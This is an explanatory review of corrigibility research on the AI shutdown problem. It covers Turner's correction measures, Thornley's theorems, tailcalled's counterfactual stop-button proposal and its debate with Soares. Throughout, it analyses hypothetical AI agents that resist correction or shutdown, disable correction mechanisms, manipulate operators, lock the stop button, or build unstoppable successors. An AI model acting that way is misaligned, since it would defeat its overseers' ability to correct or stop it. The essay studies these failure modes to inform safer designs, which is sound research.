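Collman thought this would clear up the likely cases. Even if people spent a few thousand years reflecting before they acted, he expected them to lose less than 2%. The margin also lets the AI explain the difference between P and Q. But it has an odd effect on a loss of one point:

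| Baseline | Lowest value allowed | Value after the loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8 | 9 | Fails |
| 100 | 98 | 99 | Passes |

So the trade from (10, 10, 10) to (9, 20, 20) still fails. The hairstyle case fails as well, because 90 is below 98.

Treating a 10% loss as worse than a 1% loss is reasonable only if zero means something on the scale being used, and the zero point of a utility function is usually arbitrary. Adding 90 to the value of every outcome leaves all of a person's choices unchanged, but a fall from 10 to 9, which fails the test, becomes a fall from 100 to 99, which passes. If the baseline is −10, the AI has to deliver at least −9.8, so even an AI that changes nothing fails. Someone would have to choose a meaningful zero for each goal before applying the margin.

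Small losses can also add up. If people introduce one AI after another and compare each with the world its predecessor left behind, 35 of them could each take 2% of what remains and leave people with less than half of what they started with. Collman wanted a way to calculate the right margin for a given set of goals, but didn't see how.

### A way of analyzing AI

Turner's broader reply was that he had never meant an AI to choose its policy by checking this condition. That would be extremely hard, since it would require calculating what people could achieve for every goal they might have. He meant non-obstruction as a way to understand why people want corrigible AI. He compared it to Kepler's laws, which describe how planets move but aren't a method for getting to the moon.

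This is a good answer to the worry that an AI would lock in the hairstyle utopia to satisfy the rule, because on Turner's account nobody would build an AI to satisfy it. It is a weaker answer to the case of P and Q, because someone who used the original condition only to analyze an AI would still have to call the AI obstructive for giving good advice. Collman made much the same point when he replied that the condition must be some kind of constraint and that it seemed to rule out behavior people would want.

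## Counting the corrections a person could make (Turner, 2021)

Non-obstruction concerns what people can achieve with an AI switched on. Turner asked a narrower question about how many different ways people could change the AI itself. He began with the agent that people can send to place A, B or C, and *Does broad corrigibility imply VNM-incoherence?* (Turner, 2021) works out its incentives in full.

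### Three places and a way to refuse

The agent starts in B and has ten steps. Its only reward comes at the last step and depends on where it ends up. On the first step it can move left, move right, do nothing or disable the correction mechanism. If it disables the mechanism, it can go anywhere for the rest of the episode. If it does anything else, people replace its policy with one that goes to A, regardless of its own preferences.

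Turner distinguishes two grades of corrigibility to a new policy. An agent is weakly corrigible if at least one of its optimal policies leaves the mechanism intact, and strictly corrigible if all of them do. A weakly corrigible agent may therefore have another optimal policy that disables the mechanism.

To count the reward functions that pass, suppose first that the reward can depend on whether people corrected the agent as well as on where it is. There are four possible endings: corrected in A, uncorrected in A, uncorrected in B and uncorrected in C. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these endings in 24 ways, and the agent strictly prefers to accept correction only in the 6 where "corrected in A" gets the 4, which is 1/4 of them. If two rewards tie for the highest, the agent never strictly prefers correction, so no set of four numbers gives a fraction above 1/4.

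If the reward depends only on the place where the agent ends up, the three places can be ranked in six orders, and A comes first in two of them, or 1/3. In those two orders the agent is still only weakly corrigible, because it could disable the mechanism and walk to A for the same reward. The figure of 1/3 assumes that no two places tie for best. With rewards of 5, 5 and 0, the share rises to 2/3.

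With n places, the two fractions become 1/(n + 1) and 1/n, so in a world with 99 places only about 1% of the orders favor correction. This is because the agent has many possible endings if it disables the mechanism but only one if it accepts correction. Turner's argument builds on the more general theory in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which proves that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make optimal policies tend to seek power.

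These are fractions of reward functions, not estimates of how often real agents would resist correction, since designers don't pick rewards by shuffling numbers. In 2023, Turner added a note to his argument calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment." He had come to think that it treated rewards as goals, when in practice they mainly adjust an agent's behavior during training, and that real agents don't follow optimal policies.

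The calculation also assumes that the agent can't influence which correction people make. Suppose instead that people would send it to A if it moved left, to B if it waited and to C if it moved right. Every reward function would then be at least weakly corrigible, because the agent could reach its favorite place by steering the people who were supposed to correct it. Turner points out that the more the correction depends on the state of the world, the less reason an agent has to avoid correction and the more reason it may have to manipulate people into a convenient one.

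### Accepting every correction

If an agent accepts correction to A only because A was already its favorite place, people gain very little control over it. They want to be able to change their minds, so the agent should accept correction to B and C as well.

Take the correction to C. For the agent to be strictly corrigible, its reward has to satisfy

R(C, corrected) > max{R(A), R(B), R(C)}

where the three rewards on the right are for uncorrected endings. If the reward depends only on the place, the left side is just R(C), and R(C) can't be greater than a maximum that includes R(C). Strict corrigibility is therefore impossible even for this one correction. Weak corrigibility requires only that C be at least tied for best. But an agent that is weakly corrigible to all three corrections must then rate all three places equally, so every policy is optimal, including the one that disables the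 mechanism.

Rewarding the agent for being corrected can give it a reason to trick people into correcting it. If every corrected ending is worth 10 and every uncorrected one is worth 0, the agent strictly prefers to accept all three corrections. But if people are happy with the agent and don't plan to correct it, it would earn 0 by leaving them alone and 10 by tricking them into a correction, if it could. The oversized shutdown reward has the same problem. Making the two kinds of ending equally valuable would remove the reason for the trick, but the agent would again lose nothing by disabling the mechanism and going to the same place.

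Turner traces this to the fixed ranking that rewards for final states give the endings. When people want to send the agent to C, "corrected in C" has to rank above "uncorrected in C," but when they don't want to correct it, the same ranking gives the agent a reason to make them do so. The "VNM" in the title refers to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, under which an agent whose preferences over gambles satisfy four conditions behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility. A preference that changes with what people would do by default doesn't fit this description if the gambles are only about final states.

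One commenter illustrated the point with an agent that should go right along a hallway when a switch is set to R and left when it is set to L. If someone flips the switch to L and then back to R, the agent passes the same spot going right, then left, then right. No fixed ranking of spots explains this behavior. Another commenter noted that the argument still allows an agent to rewrite its utility function after each correction.

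Another reader objected that Turner's proof covers only rewards for final states. A utility function that scores the whole history can penalize disabling the mechanism, wherever the agent ends up. Elsewhere in the discussion, Turner gave a version that mostly works in his example, and credited it to the Discord user AI_WAIFU. It assigns 0 to any history in which the agent disables the mechanism. Every other history gets a positive value that depends on the final state. If A is worth 3, B is worth 2 and C is worth 1, an agent that people are about to send to C gets 1 if it complies and 0 if it disables the mechanism. It also gets no bonus for being corrected.

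Turner called this kind of solution hacky because it picks out the bad action and forbids it. The reader thought such prohibitions might be necessary, since corrigibility is a preference about how an agent reaches an outcome, not which outcome it reaches. That seems right, and it limits what the impossibility proof shows. But the prohibition works well here because this small world has only one action labeled "disable." In the real world, designers would have to forbid every way of avoiding correction, including ways they hadn't thought of.

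A different commenter applied a correction term like Holtman's to the three places and found that the agent had no incentive to disable the mechanism or manipulate anyone, but might still manipulate people out of indifference. If people are going to correct the agent at the second step anyway, the agent could manipulate them into it at the first step and then erase their memory of the manipulation. An agent whose utility depends only on the final result is indifferent, because the result is the same either way. Turner replied that this falls short of strict corrigibility, and that Attainable Utility Preservation doesn't have this problem.

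### What Thornley's theorems add

Turner's proof is about final states, but Thornley proves three theorems about agents that may care about everything that happens along the way. By the first, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it, given six conditions, including that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and doesn't object to manipulating the button as such. The second theorem is about how hard it is for a useful agent to have no preference. Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts before either an early or a late shutdown, and always prefers more facts when the timing is the same. There are 36 ways to pair an early outcome with a late one. If the agent can compare any two options and its preferences are consistent, each early outcome can tie with at most one late outcome,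 so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs. By the third theorem, an agent with even a little patience will sometimes accept a loss now to influence the button later. Suppose an agent would give up one fact today to discover five tomorrow instead of three, and is indifferent between discovering three tomorrow and being shut down. It would then give up a fact today to avoid the shutdown and discover five. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up.

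Thornley used the theorems to guide the search for solutions, because an agent that can be trusted to leave the button alone must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. He was exploring agents that violate completeness, the condition that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or considers them equally good.

### Corrigibility measured in bits

Weak and strict corrigibility are yes-or-no tests of one correction at a time. But an agent that people can send only to A is less correctable than one they can send to A or B. *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* (Turner, 2021) proposes a numerical measure of this difference.

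Turner considers a game between a person and an AI, each of whom has a policy. At every step they both act, the state of the world changes, and a fixed rule determines each player's next policy from the current policy, the state and the two actions. Under this rule, for example, typing a new program into a terminal might replace the AI's policy. Neither player controls the rule, and Turner doesn't assume that either is trying to maximize anything.

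The AI's score is

C = max over p of I(Hₜ ; Aₙ)

Here Hₜ is the person's policy now, Aₙ is the AI's policy at a later time n, and p is a probability distribution over all the policies the person could think of. The calculation takes the current state and the AI's current policy as given. The I stands for mutual information, the amount that learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

We can measure uncertainty in bits by counting the yes-or-no questions needed to remove it. If the AI will have one of four equally likely policies, we need two questions to find out which, so our uncertainty is 2 bits. If the person also has four possible policies, and each installs a different policy in the AI, we can work out the AI's policy from the person's, so the mutual information is 2 bits. If a faulty terminal installs the same policy for two of the four requests, only three results are possible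 and the score is at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If every request produces the same AI, the score is 0. In general, a person who can reliably install any of N different policies has log₂ N bits of influence.

The maximum over p means the score doesn't depend on what the person is likely to do. Say the person wants the first of the four policies 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. The mutual information is then only 0.24 bits, because we could usually guess the result in advance. But the AI would still obey any of the four requests, so Turner's formula uses the distribution that gives the highest result. Here that is an equal chance for each policy, and the score stays at 2 bits. Turner took the idea from "empowerment," an existing measure of how much influence an agent has over its environment.

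The score depends on the AI's policy, not its individual actions. An AI that jumps left whenever the person jumps left is following the same policy throughout, so the copying adds nothing to its score. The score is 0 if the AI kills or disables the person before any change to its policy can take effect. If the person can change only one bit of the policy per turn, the score is at most 1 after one turn and 10 after ten.

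### Painting the walls

Turner's main example is a room with blue walls that the person and the AI can each try to paint red or keep blue. The person can also use a terminal to install any policy in the AI. Only the AI's action matters on the first turn, so it can interfere before the person does anything. It can do nothing, switch the terminal off, persuade the person to choose a color, try to manipulate the person with some chance of success, or force a color on the room. If manipulation succeeds, the room gets the color the AI chose and any attempt to change the AI's policy fails. Forcing a color always has this effect.

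To put numbers on this, suppose the terminal offers four replacements for the AI's current policy, and the person must choose one of them in a single turn:

| What the AI does | Chance that the new policy takes effect | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only persuades | 100% | 2 bits |
| Manipulates with a 50% success rate | 50% | 1 bit |
| Manipulates with a 90% success rate | 10% | 0.2 bits |
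| Forces a color, or switches off the terminal beforehand | 0% | 0 bits |

If the person had a second turn, they would succeed in making the change 75% of the time against manipulation that works 50% of the time on each turn, and the score would rise to 1.5 bits. The score therefore depends on n, and an AI that scores poorly after one turn may score much better after twenty.

Persuasion leaves the score unchanged because the person can ignore it. In Turner's game, persuasion overrides a half-hearted attempt to paint the room but not a determined one. Outside the game, he thinks of honest persuasion as offering true and unfiltered considerations, so what people do with them still depends on what they want, whereas manipulation overrides their choice whatever they want.

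Turner notes that under almost any reward for the state of the room, the AI does best by forcing one color or the other, so an AI that maximized such a reward would get the minimum score. The wall example agrees with the result about the three places in this respect.

One commenter objected that the game works only because its rules specify which actions count as manipulation. Listing them is easy in a toy example, but in a real application the AI could use any form of manipulation that the designers forgot to list. Turner replied that he had skipped such practical problems because he was proposing a measurement and not a solution. But the objection still affects the measurement, because calculating a score for a real AI would require a model of how people respond to everything it might tell them. Non-obstruction required the same kind of model.

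### What a high score allows

Turner gave the first counterexample himself. An AI waits until the person has communicated a new policy, kills the person, and then installs the policy exactly as requested. The AI's later policy still depends fully on the person's earlier one, so the score is high. Turner accepts that the AI is literally correctable here, and suggests that the harm to the person might be a separate matter. The formula also counts only the correction that takes effect by time n. The score would be 0 if we calculated it again from just after the killing, because nobody would be left to make another change. A milder version can occur in the wall game if the AI switches off the terminal on the same turn that the person uses it. The person's change still goes through, but the terminal is off afterward.

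An AI could also install the opposite of whatever the person requests. If "go left" always produces an AI that goes right, and "go right" one that goes left, we can predict the AI's policy from the request just as well as if it had obeyed. The score is 1 bit in both cases. A simple, consistent reversal may not do much harm, because a person who understood it could ask for the opposite of what they wanted. But the AI could scramble a million requests in a way nobody understood, and its score would not drop as long as each request led to a different policy. Turner mentions reversal as a sign that his measure doesn't capture whether the AI does what people ask. The pseudonymous critic tailcalled, in *tailcalled comments on Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, suspected that this was a bigger problem than Turner made it sound.

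The formula can also give a high score to an AI that lets people change only what it does in situations that never occur. Suppose an AI has two possible responses to each of 110 situations, only 10 of which will occur. It scores 100 bits if people can change only its responses to the 100 that won't occur, but 10 bits if they can change only its responses to the 10 that will.

Turner noticed this too, and argued that the problem disappears if the person can install any policy at all. An AI that allowed every change would score 110 bits, so one that steered people toward the imaginary situations would lose 10 bits. This answer works when people have enough time to specify a whole policy, but if they can enter only 10 bits by time n, changes for imaginary situations score as well as changes for real ones. tailcalled added that an AI built to maximize the score would have a reason to offer the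 irrelevant changes first, because a more consequential change might stop it from looking for further ways to be corrected.

In another of tailcalled's examples, the AI agrees to do whatever people ask, but only if they first enter a chamber where it will torture them forever. No sane person would accept, so nobody would correct this AI. Yet "enter the chamber and then ask for policy 3" is a policy that people can think of, and the maximum over p can give it as much weight as any other, so the AI gets a full score for obeying requests that it has made sure nobody will make. The same thing happens if the AI locks someone in a box with a password-protected computer that gives complete control over the AI. If the password is a ten-digit number, one of ten billion possible guesses unlocks the computer, and the formula can put all its weight on policies that begin with that guess. tailcalled thought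 we would probably want to exclude such policies from the set available to the person, but that it would be difficult to say how.

Replacing the maximum with the person's real probabilities would deal with the chamber and the box, but the measure would then give an AI a lower score because its principal was decisive. The person who wants the first policy 97% of the time would have only 0.24 bits of influence over a perfectly obedient AI, and a person who was completely certain would have none.

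### Many bad choices and fewer good ones

Even if people could make every correction easily and at no cost, the formula would still treat all of them as equally valuable. Another commenter on *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* compared this to the opening of *Anna Karenina*, on the grounds that the AI policies that make people happy are much alike, while there are many more ways to make them unhappy. There might be 10³⁰ good policies and 10⁵⁰ bad ones. The scores are then as follows:

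| Policies the person can install | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the good ones | 10³⁰ | 99.7 bits |
| Only the bad ones | 10⁵⁰ | 166.1 bits |
| All of them | 10⁵⁰ + 10³⁰ | 166.1 bits |

An AI that lets people choose any disastrous policy, but no good one, scores 66 bits more than one that lets them choose any good policy. The last row is perhaps even worse for the formula. Giving people access to every good policy, when they previously had only bad ones, raises the score by about 0.00000000000000000001 bits, so whether people can fix the AI has almost no effect on the result.

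The commenter suggested giving more weight to the changes that people care about, either by including human utility in the formula or by estimating which changes people might want. The commenter also suggested replacing the set of policies a person could think of with a sliding scale, where a policy's accessibility is 1 divided by the expected cost of finding it and switching to it. A correction with an expected cost of 2 would have an accessibility of 0.5, and one with an expected cost of a million would have an accessibility of 0.000001. This scale would greatly reduce the credit an AI gets for the torture chamber or the unknown password. It would also account for manipulation that makes a correction harder to think of without ruling it out.

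Both changes require someone to judge what is good or bad for people, which Turner's formula had avoided. The commenter thought that by leaving out that judgment, Turner was in effect assuming people were indifferent to many things they strongly care about. They also thought non-obstruction captured what people want much better, and weren't yet sure the new measure was more than a curiosity.

Turner accepted most of the criticism but said it missed his purpose, which was to think about what corrigibility is, not to propose a way to make AI corrigible. He thought the measure captured a "shard" of corrigibility, and he edited his proposal to make his purpose clearer. He already considered the measure insufficient for the kinds of corrigibility people really want, hard to calculate, and "definitely not safe for a smart AI to optimize against."

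His reply answers the objections about what an AI would do to raise its score, since he never meant to build an AI that tried to raise it. It doesn't answer the objection about the 10⁵⁰ bad policies, because an evaluator who only wanted to compare two AIs would still rank them in the wrong order. Low scores are more informative, but they can also mislead. If no one can reach an AI on a distant space probe, it scores 0 even if it would accept any correction it received.

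tailcalled had a further doubt about using the formula as an objective. What people want to control is the effects of an AI's policy, and these are a long way from the policy itself. tailcalled had already suggested a related approach, which works by imagining that the person makes a different choice.

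## Rewarding the AI under imagined human choices (tailcalled, 2021)

Turner offered his formula only as a measure. *Stop button* (tailcalled, 2021) proposes an objective for the AI to maximize:

U = B_s + V_f

V is the designers' original utility function, which may be unsafe. B is 1 if someone or something presses the stop button and the AI shuts down within about a minute, and 0 otherwise. The subscripts stand for interventions on what people want. B_s is the value B would have if people wanted to stop the AI, and V_f is the value V would have if nobody did. The AI's utility is B_s + V_f, whatever people actually want.

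Suppose V is worth 10 if the AI keeps running and 0 if it shuts down at once:

| What the AI does | B_s | V_f | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the choice to people | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Locks the button away | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Presses the button itself | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The AI loses one point for locking the button, because people who wanted to stop it couldn't, and ten points for pressing it, because it would shut down even if nobody wanted it to.

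The AI also gains nothing by changing what people want. Suppose a publicity campaign would cut the real chance that people want to stop the AI from 50% to 1%, but would lower V by 0.1. An AI that got 1 point for a real shutdown and 10 for really staying on would run the campaign, because its expected total would rise from 5.5 to about 9.8. Under U, the campaign would lower the total from 11 to 10.9, because B_s is calculated as if people want to stop the AI and V_f as if they don't, so a change in real opinion affects neither. Tricking people into pressing the button gains the AI nothing for the same reason.

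Holtman's agent was indifferent to its button, but this one has a reason to keep the button in working order. If people came to trust a friendly AI so much that they decided to destroy the button, B_s would fall, so the AI would score higher by explaining why they should keep it. If hostile aliens tried to press the button, the AI could fight them off without lowering its score, provided it still pressed the button for any person who wanted that. But if the aliens altered people's brains to make them want a shutdown, the AI would press the button for them and still get the maximum score.

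The button also doesn't deter the AI from behaving badly, because V_f assumes that people won't stop it. Any incentive for the AI to please people has to come from V.

### How to set a wish

To calculate the two terms, the AI needs a causal model of the world with a variable for "a human wants to press the button." It simulates the future while constantly resetting that variable to the chosen value. tailcalled suggests building the simulation from two parts, one that predicts physical events and one that predicts what people do, connected only through people's bodies. The designers could then replace the simulated people with ones who have different wishes, without changing the physics. They would train the AI on pairs of simulations, rewarding it for B when people want to stop it and for V when they don't.

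The imagined people also have to behave like real ones. If they always ran straight at the button, the AI might learn to allow a shutdown only when someone ran at the button.

This proposal requires designers to identify a person's wish to press a button in the AI's model of the world, whereas Holtman's method requires them to identify the button press itself. One commenter said the proposal would be progress only if wanting to press a button was easier to specify than other human wants, which seemed plausible but unclear. Another noticed that it resembled the methods of Armstrong and Holtman, but couldn't follow the description well enough to program it in a toy world. tailcalled replied with a simpler version for a grid world, where the AI models a person as pursuing a reward with some random exploration. The designers then replace that reward with one for pressing the button or one for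 not pressing it.

tailcalled saw the main difference from Armstrong's method in what the intervention changes, which is people's behavior and not the AI's values. Designs that intervene on the button have a different effect. *stop buttons and causal graphs* describes an AI that ignores a hand moving toward its button and switches off only when it sees the press, whereas tailcalled's AI would treat the moving hand as a reason to help. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) also intervenes on the button, using two subagents that each assume a different state for it.

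### The faults tailcalled listed

The first fault is that the AI can gain by delegating its work. If there is a 1% chance that an accident, such as a falling object, will press the button, then leaving the choice to people lowers V_f to 9.9 and the total to 10.9. If the AI first builds a successor without a button to carry on its work, an accident no longer matters, so V_f returns to 10. B_s stays at 1 because B concerns only the original AI, which still stops on request. The total is then 11, so the AI is slightly better off with a successor that nobody can stop. Even without accidents, it would have no reason to connect its successors to the button. In one of tailcalled's examples, people stop the AI in time, but its drones go on to kill everyone, and both terms are still high.

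tailcalled thought it might help to subtract a measure of the AI's impact, calculated as if someone had pressed the button, but hadn't worked this out. It would require an impact measure that covers successors, and Armstrong had already shown how hard that was for Attainable Utility Preservation.

A related trick raised later in the discussion was for the AI to press its own button at the start, having arranged to restart a minute later. That would secure the point for B, and the AI could then pursue V without having to account for the button again.

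The AI would also monitor people constantly. Someone who wants to press the button might trip on the way to it. If that happens 2% of the time, B_s is only 0.98, and the AI can gain up to 0.02 by watching for signs that someone wants to press the button and pressing it for them. It can never be quite certain that it has noticed everyone who wants to, so it can always gain a little more by watching more closely. tailcalled didn't consider this a terrible problem, but would have preferred an AI that was less obsessed with its button.

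Dead people can't show that they want to stop the AI, so the AI also has a reason to keep them alive. This is mostly good, but in the worst case the AI would keep people alive in conditions worse than death. The designers also have to decide whose wishes count. If V_f requires that no human anywhere wants to stop the AI, that requirement will never be met. If only people nearby count, it is unclear what the AI should do when nobody is nearby.

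If V is too large relative to B, the AI may also lock the button to prevent accidental presses. With a 10% chance of an accidental press, leaving the button alone is worth 1 + 9 = 10, the same as locking it. Above 10%, the AI would lock the button unless it could find a way to block only the accidents. If V were worth up to 1,000, the threshold would be 0.1%. A commenter raised a similar worry about false alarms, such as a fabricated camera image of someone pressing the button. tailcalled agreed that the designers would have to weigh the sizes of the two utilities against how bad each kind of mistake would be. With this formula, designers don't have to balance the payoffs to prevent manipulation, but they still have to do so to protect the button.

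### An AI that works out which case it is in

An AI trained this way acts as if it were initially 50% sure it should stop and 50% sure it should continue. It treats people's behavior as evidence about which is true, and assumes that nothing it does can affect that behavior. tailcalled describes this as respecting people's free will.

One commenter pointed out that the evidence could also count against keeping the button. Suppose nobody has gone near it for years, and the AI now thinks there is only a 1% chance that it is in the case where it should stop. With the same 1% risk of an accident, the sums come out as follows:

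| Chance that it should stop | Expected gain from locking the button | Expected loss from locking it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 0.099 | 0.01 |

At first the AI protects the button, but later it does better by destroying it. tailcalled accepted that this would happen if the training simulations ran as long as the AI's plans. An AI that used the formula to choose each action rather than a whole policy would keep giving both terms their full weight and always prepare for both cases. tailcalled suspected that this would have its own drawbacks.

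### Soares's objections

Nate Soares, the first author of the 2015 paper on corrigibility, tested the proposal with a story about two days. On Monday, the AI's prospects worsen until it expects less than 1 from V, so it would prefer a shutdown, which is worth 1. It could frighten people into pressing the button, but it doesn't, because only a wish set by intervention counts. On Tuesday, it starts building a machine to kill everyone, and people are desperate to stop it. Their wish wasn't set by intervention either, so the AI locks the doors and keeps building. Soares didn't see how the AI could disregard a wish it had caused on Monday but respect one it had caused on Tuesday.

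tailcalled answered that the AI can't tell the two kinds of wish apart. In training, the simulation runs with whatever the AI is doing, including building a lair, and at some point it makes people want to stop the AI. If the AI then locks the lair, it loses reward. Making people want something that they already want changes nothing, so the lesson should carry over to people who are angry about the lair. Nor would the AI learn to frighten people, because in the simulation frightening them never affects whether they reach for the button.

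Soares thought this relied too heavily on training. In every training episode, human wishes are independent of what the AI does, but in the real world they aren't. An AI clever enough to be very useful would notice the difference, and its training would no longer guarantee much about its behavior. It wouldn't need to be rewarded specifically for noticing. Natural selection never favored inventing condoms, but people invented them by combining a general ability to invent things with other desires. An AI that learned to work out what was going on because this helped it make paperclips could use the same skill on its operators.

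Soares asked tailcalled to set the training aside and describe what the finished AI would believe. The two then went through several versions, which Soares described with coin tosses. In an early version, a first coin determines what people want at the start, and a second, tossed at an unknown time, determines both what they want from then on and whether the AI should stop. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the second toss happens within a year. After a week, the chance that it has happened is only about 1%, so the AI learns almost nothing from people's wishes, and it resists shutdown in case the second toss determines that it should continue. After 20 years, the toss has almost certainly happened, and the AI takes their wishes seriously.

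tailcalled proposed to avoid this by counting every sequence in which people want to stop the AI at any point as a reason to stop, and only a complete absence of such wishes as a reason to continue. A single sign that someone wanted a shutdown would then settle the matter. Soares imagined a version where the wish could come and go, and argued that the AI would pick someone up and scare them to find out quickly whether they wanted to stop it. tailcalled replied that frightened people might hide their wish, so the AI would learn more by making the button easy to reach. But tailcalled also thought of a trick that might work once, where the AI pretends that the button is about to become inaccessible so that anyone who wants to press it will hurry.

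Soares eventually summarized the idea in a form he couldn't immediately find a flaw in. The AI is certain that people's desire to stop it rises and falls over time and that its own actions can't affect this. If the desire ever crosses a fixed threshold, the AI's utility is B, and otherwise it is V. Such an AI has no incentive to deceive people about its purposes to keep them from pressing the button. Soares called this a worthwhile observation.

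The AI still acts on a false belief, and Soares noticed that anyone could exploit this by betting against it. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 5% chance that people will want to stop it, whatever it does, but the real chance is 95% if it behaves alarmingly. Someone offers to pay the AI $1 if it behaves alarmingly and nobody wants to stop it, but the AI must pay $10 if somebody does. The AI expects to gain 45 cents but loses $9.45 on average. tailcalled gave a more worrying example, in which someone offers the AI $100,000 to do something very unsafe, payable if nobody shuts it down. The AI would take the offer because it doesn't expect the unsafe act to make a shutdown any more likely.

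Soares compared the idea with a design that he and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, had already considered. In that design too, a hidden variable determines whether the AI should shut down, and the AI thinks it can't influence the variable. When someone presses the button, the AI starts acting as if the variable were true, but it doesn't treat the button as evidence about the variable. tailcalled's AI does, which gives it a reason to keep the button but requires a falser and more fragile belief. Soares thought the proposal had "the core of a good idea", but it did little to raise his hopes of a satisfying solution.

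Soares and tailcalled never agreed on whether the AI would see through its training. Soares thought an intelligent agent would be very surprised that physics explained everything except its operators' wishes, and he distrusted any plan that depended on an AI failing to discover a fact. tailcalled expected a neural network to learn the exception without questioning it. tailcalled also argued that the AI would shut down soon after people turned against it, before it could gather much evidence that they were reacting to it. This second argument is stronger because it holds even if the AI is very perceptive, but it works only if one sign of opposition is enough to make the AI shut down.

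### Planning a meal

tailcalled conceded the larger point a few weeks later in *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* (tailcalled, 2021). People want to control more than whether an AI is on, and most other kinds of control involve continuing feedback.

The original formula had also left something undefined. People can try to stop an AI immediately or after an hour, and B_s may be different in each case. The corrected formula averages over many possibilities:

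U = E[B_s] + E[V_f]

The first average covers a chosen distribution of ways people might want to stop the AI, and the second covers a distribution of ways they might not want to. In all of them, what people want does not depend on what the AI does.

In one example, an AI chooses the food for a meetup. In each training episode, the designers secretly pick a food, such as pizza, chili or a vegetable stir-fry. The simulated guests spontaneously say they want it and give random reasons, and the AI earns a reward if they get it. Since the guests' remarks are its only clue to the secret food, the AI learns to listen to them and has no reason to talk them into anything.

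At a real meetup, the AI suggests chili, and someone immediately explains why they object to eating meat. One such remark could be a coincidence, but after several, it is more likely that the guests are reacting to the AI's suggestions. The AI cared about their remarks only because it took the secret food to be their cause. If its own suggestions are the cause, it can't learn from the remarks which food will earn it a reward, so it has no reason to respect them.

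tailcalled had earlier argued that training would teach the AI not to draw this conclusion, since in training it was always false. This works only up to a point. Suppose a simulated objection happens to come right after one of the AI's suggestions 10% of the time:

| Such coincidences in a row | Chance in training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% |

An AI that listened until it had seen six objections in a row, and then ignored everyone, would behave differently from one that always listened in only one in a million of these runs of six, so training would hardly penalize it. But real guests often object to suggestions, so the AI might see six objections in a row before the food arrived. Training therefore gives almost no weight to the situation the AI is most likely to face.

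Adding more simulations doesn't help much, because the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of remarks. Ten yes-or-no remarks can occur in 1,024 sequences, and 30 in more than a billion. tailcalled concluded that the imagined possibilities should have the same statistical properties as what really happens, and that reality shouldn't look like an astronomical coincidence by comparison. The stop button avoids the problem only because it needs a single bit of information, and the AI can shut down at the first sign that the person wants to stop it, even if they later change their mind.

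### Attempts at a repair

tailcalled considered two repairs and rejected both. Judging the AI by its worst case over all the imagined behaviors, and not by the average, would give the rare sequences more influence, but the worst cases are likely to be extreme and unhelpful. Making the imagined people more realistic would mean letting them react to the AI, and an AI that controls when people react has some control over what they want. tailcalled ruled this out because the whole method depends on denying the AI that control.

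A comment added to *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* proposes a way to get realistic human reactions without giving the AI an incentive to manipulate them. The designers simulate how people respond to the AI's current policy π, then adjust those responses so that people do or don't try to stop the AI. They then look for a better policy while keeping the adjusted responses fixed. The AI gets credit for handling the reactions well but not for changing them. Such an optimizer is called myopic because it ignores some effects of its choices.

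But once the policy changes, people react to the new one, and the improvement may turn out to be a step backward. The process could also go back and forth forever. To make it better behaved, tailcalled considered a different score. Let u(p, π) be the utility of policy p when people react as they would to π. The score is then

u*(π) = u(π, π) − max over p of u(p, π)

This score is never above zero, and it equals zero only when no other policy would do better against the reactions that π provokes. If policy A earns 8 but another policy would earn 9.5 against the same reactions, A's score is −1.5. If policy B earns 3 and no other policy would earn more against the reactions to B, its score is 0, so B ranks above A. tailcalled noted that the new score no longer leaves out the AI's influence on people, but subtracts something in the hope of canceling it. The example suggests that the subtraction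 might not cancel that influence, because an AI could improve its score by provoking reactions that leave it with no better option.

In early 2022, tailcalled tried combining interventions with ordinary conditions. Let S be the condition that people really do come to want to stop the AI, for whatever reason, and F the condition that they don't. For either condition C, define

Control(C) = E[B_s | C] + E[V_f | C]

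The AI then maximizes Control(S) + Control(F), which means people should be able to decide whether it runs, both in futures where they turn against it and in futures where they don't. Because the conditions select futures in which people's wishes arise naturally, the simulated people can react to the AI much as real people would.

This creates a new link between the AI's policy and the cases it faces, and tailcalled quickly found a worrying example. Suppose the AI immediately seizes the stop button and starts mass-producing paperclips in full view of everyone. Under S, people soon want to stop it. The AI can then check whether they still want to stop it after the intervention, and shut down if they do or make more paperclips if they don't.

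Only the other condition seemed to discourage this plan. Under F, nobody wants to stop the AI even though it is obviously dangerous, which tailcalled could explain only by something as extreme as a black hole swallowing the Earth. V would be low in such a future, so the AI would avoid the plan. tailcalled didn't consider this sane reasoning for an AI to rely on and wanted a more principled fix.

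## Shutdown conditions stated in causal diagrams (Carey and Everitt, 2023)

tailcalled was looking for an objective to give an AI, and kept finding unintended behavior that would score well. In *Human Control*, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt work in the opposite order. They first state conditions that an AI's policy has to meet, then prove what people gain if it meets them, and only then ask which algorithms would produce such a policy.

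### The shutdown problem as a diagram

Carey and Everitt describe the problem with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which others. An arrow into a decision means that the AI can observe that variable when it decides. Every shutdown problem contains this chain:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

D₁ is the AI's first decision. H is the person's request, which depends on what they can observe, and H = 0 is a request to shut down. D₂ is the AI's decision in response. S = 0 means that the AI has shut down, along with any subagents it has created. U is how well the person fares, with 0 as neutral. Fixed rules and random noise determine every variable except D₁ and D₂, which the AI's policy determines. Given a policy, we can calculate the effect of an intervention such as do(H = 0), which makes the person request a shutdown whether or not they otherwise would have.

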